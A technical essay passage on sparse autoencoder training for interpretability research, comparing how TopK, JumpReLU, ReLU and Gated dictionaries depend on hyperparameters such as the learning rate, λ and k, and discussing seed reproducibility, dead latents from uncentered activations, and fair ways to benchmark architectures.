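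Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. Agreement can also help decide when to stop training. A team could train two seeds in parallel on the same activations, so that the language model runs only once, and compare them at several points after a short decay. The team should exclude dead latents, avoid comparing just after resampling, and subtract the score that random dictionaries get. If agreement is still rising when the loss is flat, more training is worthwhile for anyone who intends to study individual latents.

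Waiting for full agreement would be a mistake, because some of the disagreement is unrelated to the length of training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it approach the same latents as the data grows, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the best dictionary is unique. Gerasimov and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is. Different seeds recovered the part of the activation space that contained their least reproducible latents, but each seed divided it up differently. Lack of data probably doesn't explain most of these differences, because the latents were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or about 9,000 times in 5 million, although a few frequent ones may raise that average.

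Further training can even reduce reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often across seeds, then briefly trained it to reconstruct the activations. Some of its latents moved to directions that appear less often in runs with other seeds. The reconstruction loss evidently rewards some directions that are specific to one run, so combining several runs may yield more reproducible latents than extending one.

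## Whether some architectures need less tuning

Gao and colleagues recommend TopK partly because it simplifies tuning. An architecture can do that by having fewer settings or by being less sensitive to bad ones. TopK removes one setting, the sparsity coefficient λ. It is much less clear whether any architecture is less sensitive to a wrong learning rate, because few experiments have varied the rate for several architectures under otherwise equal conditions.

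### The settings of each architecture

Every architecture has one setting that controls sparsity and some others that usually come with it:

| Architecture | Sparsity setting | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and Gated | λ | how λ rises at the start, how often to resample |
| JumpReLU | λ | how λ rises, initial threshold, bandwidth of the threshold gradient |
| TopK and BatchTopK | k | size and weight of the auxiliary loss, when a latent counts as dead |

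Resampling and the auxiliary loss both deal with dead latents, and either can be used with other architectures. The auxiliary loss also seems to need little tuning. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents it uses to a power of two close to d/2, usually gave it a weight of 1/32, and found that training was not extremely sensitive to either choice. The main saving therefore comes from replacing λ with k. Someone still has to choose k, but setting k = 64 gives an L0 of 64, whereas the L0 for a given λ is known only after training.

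How much work this saves depends on the goal. Suppose a team tries four learning rates and wants one dictionary with an L0 of 128. That takes four runs with TopK. It takes 20 with ReLU if the team tries five values of λ, and probably none of those runs will have an L0 of exactly 128. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs to compare the other architectures with TopK at that L0. But a team that wants the whole curve of error against sparsity also needs several values of k, and trying five at each of four learning rates takes 20 runs with TopK too.

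In their benchmark on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller that automatically adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target, so the user chooses L0, as with TopK. The controller starts at the first step for JumpReLU and after the warmup of λ ends for ReLU.

An autoencoder trained with a target L0 can still miss it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the squared relative distance between L0 and a target of 256. With random noise in the pre-activations, L0 fell to 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the thresholds could adapt. At another noise level, L0 overshot the target by 30%. TopK and BatchTopK kept their sparsity with the same noise. Ordinary training does not add this noise, so the failure may be rare in practice.

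JumpReLU has one setting that the others lack. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used JumpReLU on the Qwen3 language models, lists the bandwidth of the threshold gradient as an additional hyperparameter. A latent switches on abruptly at its threshold θ, so the true gradient for θ is zero almost everywhere. The bandwidth ω is the width of the window in which tokens contribute to the approximate gradient instead. The contribution of a token inside it is

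(2θ·(dᵢ·e) − λ) / ω

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and e is the reconstruction error. The first term lowers the threshold if the latent would improve the reconstruction, and λ raises it.

Halving the bandwidth ω makes the gradient for the threshold θ noisier by the same factor as halving the batch size B. If the pre-activations have density p near the threshold, about p·ω·B tokens per batch fall inside the window. Halving ω halves their number and doubles the weight of each, so the total gradient stays the same, but its noise grows by a factor of √2. A very wide window causes a different problem, because it lets tokens influence θ even when a small change in θ would not switch them on or off.

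JumpReLU's bandwidth and initial threshold have the same units as the pre-activations, so both have to change when the scale of the inputs changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set both to 1.0 for their artificial data, and also changed the initial length of the latents to 0.5. Using a controller required no similar changes, since it acts only on λ. JumpReLU thus has more settings that a user can get wrong than TopK does. Its thresholds were also the part that failed when Goodfire stored Adam's averages in 8 bits.

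### Choosing the wrong k

When an architecture has fewer settings to tune, the remaining one, such as L0, matters more. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines what happens when L0 is too low or too high. Its experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used 1 billion tokens per dictionary and measured the similarity between decoder directions. High similarity can indicate that latents mix several concepts.

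In both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the latents had very similar directions at low L0 and did badly as probes. The similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, it rose much less for JumpReLU, which also performed much better in probing. The suggested explanation is that each JumpReLU threshold can stay near the right value for its latent even when the penalty is too weak, while BatchTopK has to fill its quota of active latents whether or not they are useful. This evidence suggests that JumpReLU tolerates too high an L0 better than BatchTopK, even though it has more settings.

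A wrong k is also hard to correct after training. When Gao and colleagues replaced k with a different value, k′, in trained TopK autoencoders, reconstruction improved as k′ increased to slightly above the original k, then became substantially worse. Training on the sum of two losses, one at k and one at 4k with an eighth of the weight, removed this problem but slightly increased the error at k. ReLU autoencoders were more flexible. Training one with a low penalty and then keeping only its largest activations sometimes gave a better result than reaching the same sparsity by training with a higher penalty.

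### A measure of tuning sensitivity

Research on language models offers a definition for the other kind of tolerance. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained each model at seven learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.3 and computed

sensitivity = average over η of [min(L(η), L_init) − L_best]

Here L(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, L_best is the lowest loss in the sweep, and L_init is the loss before training. Taking the minimum keeps diverged runs from dominating the average. A sensitivity of zero means every learning rate in the range worked equally well.

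Using this measure, Wortsman and colleagues identified changes that made language models easier to tune. Normalizing the vectors that the attention layers compare had a large effect and let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3. Longer warmup also helped. Sensitivity rose with model size, and it rose faster with depth than with width. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size made no meaningful difference.

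They found that μP kept the best learning rate constant as models grew, but did not reduce sensitivity to the learning rate. As they point out, sensitivity matters little in practice if the best rate does not change. A dictionary architecture could likewise be easy to tune because its error changes slowly with the learning rate or because its best rate is predictable. OpenAI's inverse square root rule is an attempt to predict the best rate for TopK, but it does not describe how quickly the error changes with the learning rate.

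To use the measure on dictionaries, we would have to hold L0 fixed, take normalized MSE as the loss, and center the range of learning rates on each architecture's own optimum. A common range can make one architecture look more sensitive than another when they are equally sensitive. Suppose two architectures have best rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, and the error of each rises by 0.01 times the square of the number of doublings between the actual rate and its best one. In a sweep over 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴, 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, the average excess error is 0.02 for the first and 0.06 for the second, although the two curves have the same shape. Wortsman and colleagues recommend shifting the range for this reason.

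They also caution that a model that fails at every learning rate gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, so one should always look at the full curve too. They add that the comparison loses its meaning if a change alters what the learning rate does. For dictionaries, this rules out comparing an architecture whose decoder columns have a fixed length with one whose column lengths can vary, or comparing runs that scale their inputs differently.

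### How λ hides the effect of the learning rate

L0 is easy to hold fixed with TopK but difficult with an L1 penalty, where it also depends on the learning rate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results for ReLU autoencoders on Gemma 7B that include 14 pairs of runs at the same place in the model with the same λ, one at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the other at 10⁻³. L0 typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 within a pair, and in one case by a factor of eight. It was higher at the lower learning rate in ten pairs and lower in the other four.

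Chance accounts for some of this. Two runs on the MLP output of layer 20 have identical listed settings but L0 values of 68.1 and 75.6. Even if the learning rate caused every difference, the pairs could not show which rate is better, because in 11 of the 14 pairs the run with more active latents also recovered more of the loss, which is the usual trade-off.

Learning rates have to be compared across runs at the same location in the model, so the table shows all the runs on the residual stream at layer 20.

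| λ | Learning rate | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.4 | 91.9% |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.8 | 93.7% |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.0 | 94.5% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 21.3 | 95.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 27.8 | 97.2% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 46.4 | 98.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 25.2 | 90.7% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.1 | 96.4% |

The first six runs, which include both learning rates, form a smooth curve. The last two share a λ, and both are poor runs with many dead latents. Of these two, the run with the lower learning rate recovers far more of the loss, but the run with an L0 of 27.8, which used the higher rate, beats it on both measures. L0 also does not rise consistently as λ falls. At a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, lowering λ from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduced L0 from 46.4 to 39.1.

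Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two rates made no noticeable difference to the curve, and did not sweep the baselines on these models further. The table supports their conclusion, but the higher rate is only a third above the lower one, which is too small a gap to show much about tolerance. In the example above, an error that rises by 0.01 when the rate doubles would rise by less than 0.002 over this gap, even if one of the two rates were the optimum.

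### Sweeps of different architectures

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published set of sweeps, tuning three alternatives to TopK on GPT-2 small. Glen Taggart's ProLU activation function, like JumpReLU, sets values below a learned threshold to zero and needs an approximate gradient for that threshold.

| | Learning rates | Values of λ | Other choices | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
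| ReLU | 4, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 2 resampling periods | 40 |
| Gated | 3, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 | none | 15 |
| ProLU | 3, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 2 approximate gradients | 36 |

The ReLU runs made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens and the others made six, so the 91 combinations together processed about 4 trillion tokens. TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU at equal sparsity and was comparable to Gated in dictionaries of 32,768 latents.

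These grids show how much effort went into tuning the baselines, but they don't show how sensitive each one was, because Gao and colleagues list the values they tried without the error at each. At the settings tried, ProLU with one of its two approximate gradients never reached an L0 of 25 or more, even when the penalty λ was small.

OpenAI's learning-rate grids may have stopped too low for some baselines. The sweep for TopK extended to 3.2 × 10⁻³, eight times the highest rate for ReLU and 32 times the highest for Gated. If a baseline did best at the top of its grid, its optimum may lie higher. DeepMind trained its Gated autoencoders at 3 × 10⁻⁴ with batches of 4,096 tokens, which would become 1.7 × 10⁻³ at OpenAI's batch size under the square-root rule. This suggests that OpenAI may have undertuned the Gated runs, but the evidence is weak because the two teams also scaled their inputs and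 losses differently and used different values of β1.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind chose a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ by sweeping the ReLU baseline on a one-layer model, then used it for every Gated run. Gated SAEs beat ReLU SAEs on that model even though the learning rate was chosen for ReLU, which makes the result convincing. It also shows that Gated SAEs could perform well without their own tuning, at least on that model.

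On Gemma 7B, the comparison is harder to interpret because the ReLU runs used learning rates of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. The team changed the learning rate when it started dividing the reconstruction loss by the average input length, which it hoped would help settings transfer between models. At layer 6, a Gated dictionary with an L0 of 14.3 recovered 99.4% of the loss and had about 129,000 live latents. The best ReLU dictionary of similar sparsity, with an L0 of 25.4, recovered 97.9% and had about 76,000 live latents, although it started with 50% more latents than the Gated one. A lower learning rate might have kept more of the ReLU latents alive, so some of the gap at this layer may be due to tuning.

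End-to-end training changes the objective instead of the architecture, so that the dictionary learns to preserve the language model's predictions, not only its activations. On layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁴ left fewer latents alive for the same damage to the predictions, with both the ordinary and the end-to-end objective. Up to a point, these higher rates also improved the trade-off for very sparse dictionaries, while denser ones stayed the same or got worse. The number of live latents was more sensitive to the learning rate with the end-to-end objective. With both objectives, high rates could make L0 climb steadily after an initial fall, especially in later layers. The best rate can therefore depend on the desired sparsity, which a single figure for an architecture's sensitivity would not show.

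Research on image models provides wider grids. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents on 100 million image patches and tried 24 combinations of learning rate and λ in each setting. Both the learning rate and λ went up to 0.1. For d = 1,024, a learning rate of 0.1 allows Adam to move a decoder column by more than three times its length in one step, so part of the grid probably could not have worked. For a later experiment on butterflies with TopK dictionaries, they tried only half as many combinations, using three learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ and four values of k. The narrower range may simply reflect what they had learned from the earlier sweeps.

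They selected the best dictionary in each grid by how well single latents identified known objects, which led to very different sparsity levels. The chosen ReLU dictionary had an L0 of 379, and the one with the nested Matryoshka objective had 6.5. Adding TopK to the nested objective brought L0 to 64 and gave the best score of the three, 0.479 compared with 0.441 and 0.402. Because L0 differs by a factor of up to 58, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the architecture. The choice of λ mainly determined how sparse each dictionary was, so the architectures were not tuned for the same problem.

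None of these experiments measures sensitivity as Wortsman and colleagues define it, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of dictionary architectures that does. SAEBench and the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could both be used for one, but their published comparisons cover dictionary quality, not how much that quality drops when the learning rate is wrong.

### When the inputs matter more than the learning rate

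A recipe that works without tuning on one model can fail on another for reasons unrelated to the learning rate. Simon, Adams and Zou (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained TopK dictionaries on language, image, protein and genome models. They used the same architecture and the same sweep of learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and kept the run with the lowest error for each model. Dictionaries without dead latents were possible on all the language models. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, 72% of the latents were dead, and for many protein and image models, even the lowest-error run left most latents dead.

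The cause is a large constant part in the activations. Write μ for the mean activation and σ for the vector of standard deviations of its coordinates. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder direction wᵢ is

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, a latent whose direction points away from μ never has a positive pre-activation. Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that are dead from the start as a function of γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖:

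dead in a ReLU model ≈ Φ(−C/γ)

dead in a TopK model ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 if the test for dead latents uses 100,000 inputs. TopK does worse because a latent must not only have a positive pre-activation but also be among the k largest on at least one input. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formulas give:

| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK |
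|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, Simon and colleagues measured 98% dead latents at initialization. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU.

Training can revive these latents once the decoder bias has learned the mean, but Adam moves each coordinate of the bias by only about the learning rate, η, per step. Simon and colleagues give the example of a coordinate that is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. At the highest learning rate in their sweep, the bias would need about a million steps to reach 1,000, and at 10⁻⁵ it would need about 100 million. In their experiments with high γ, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. OpenAI's auxiliary loss helped latents that were repeatedly left out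 of the top k, but not those with permanently negative pre-activations.

Subtracting the mean from the inputs reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, another protein model, without any auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues get a similar benefit by starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations. TopK's reputation for being easy to train therefore depends partly on centering the inputs. Without it, TopK is the more fragile architecture at the start of training. Looking for the fault by sweeping the learning rate would take a lot of compute, and a sensitivity score would miss it, because a dictionary that does badly at every rate appears insensitive.

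### One recipe for every architecture

Many comparisons avoid separate tuning and give every architecture the same learning rate. Bussmann and colleagues trained the architectures in their BatchTopK paper at 3 × 10⁻⁴, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same rate for all five of theirs. The danger is that the rate suits one architecture better than another. With the quadratic curve from above, and u as the number of doublings between the shared rate and an architecture's best rate, the measured difference in error between architectures A and B is

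measured difference = true difference + c_A·u_A² − c_B·u_B²

where c is the curvature of each architecture's error. Suppose that the error of both rises by 2% at one doubling. If the shared rate is ideal for A but four times too low for B, B's error will be 8% higher than it needs to be. That is a larger penalty than halving the compute on OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, so it could easily decide a comparison.

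A shared learning rate can also favor one dictionary width over others. The default rule in the dictionary_learning library gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ at about 7,300 latents. If that default is right for BatchTopK, a fixed rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is too high for wider dictionaries. ReLU and JumpReLU have no comparable rule, so we cannot say whether the same rate is too high or too low for them.

One argument for equal settings is that separate tuning can also bias a comparison. Researchers know their new method better than its competitors and may spend more runs on it. Readers can check a shared learning rate more easily than the effort spent tuning several. Having more attempts also improves the best result by chance. For each value of λ, OpenAI's grid contained eight ReLU runs but only three Gated runs. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the best of eight will on average be 1.4s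 better than a typical run, and the best of three 0.85s better. The imbalance strengthens the conclusion about ReLU, which performed worse than TopK despite having the most attempts. It slightly weakens the finding that Gated only matched TopK.

Comparing architectures at equal settings shows which works best with a default recipe, but not which is best after tuning. The settings are also rarely as equal as they look. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same learning rate across architectures but adjusted three other settings for JumpReLU because the standard ones performed less well on their data. This was sensible, since JumpReLU's bandwidth has no counterpart in the other architectures, but it means JumpReLU received some tuning despite the shared learning rate.

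A fairer comparison would give each architecture equal tuning effort rather than the same settings. Each would get the same number of runs at the same L0, with learning rates spaced evenly around its own best value. On the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the controller can hold L0 at a target, testing five architectures at seven learning rates with three seeds each would require 105 runs, or 26 to 35 hours on a single H100. These runs would measure both the best error of each architecture and its sensitivity to learning rate. Repeating them with a large constant added to the inputs, once with centering and once without, would show whether the ranking holds under the conditions that Simon and colleagues found in protein models.
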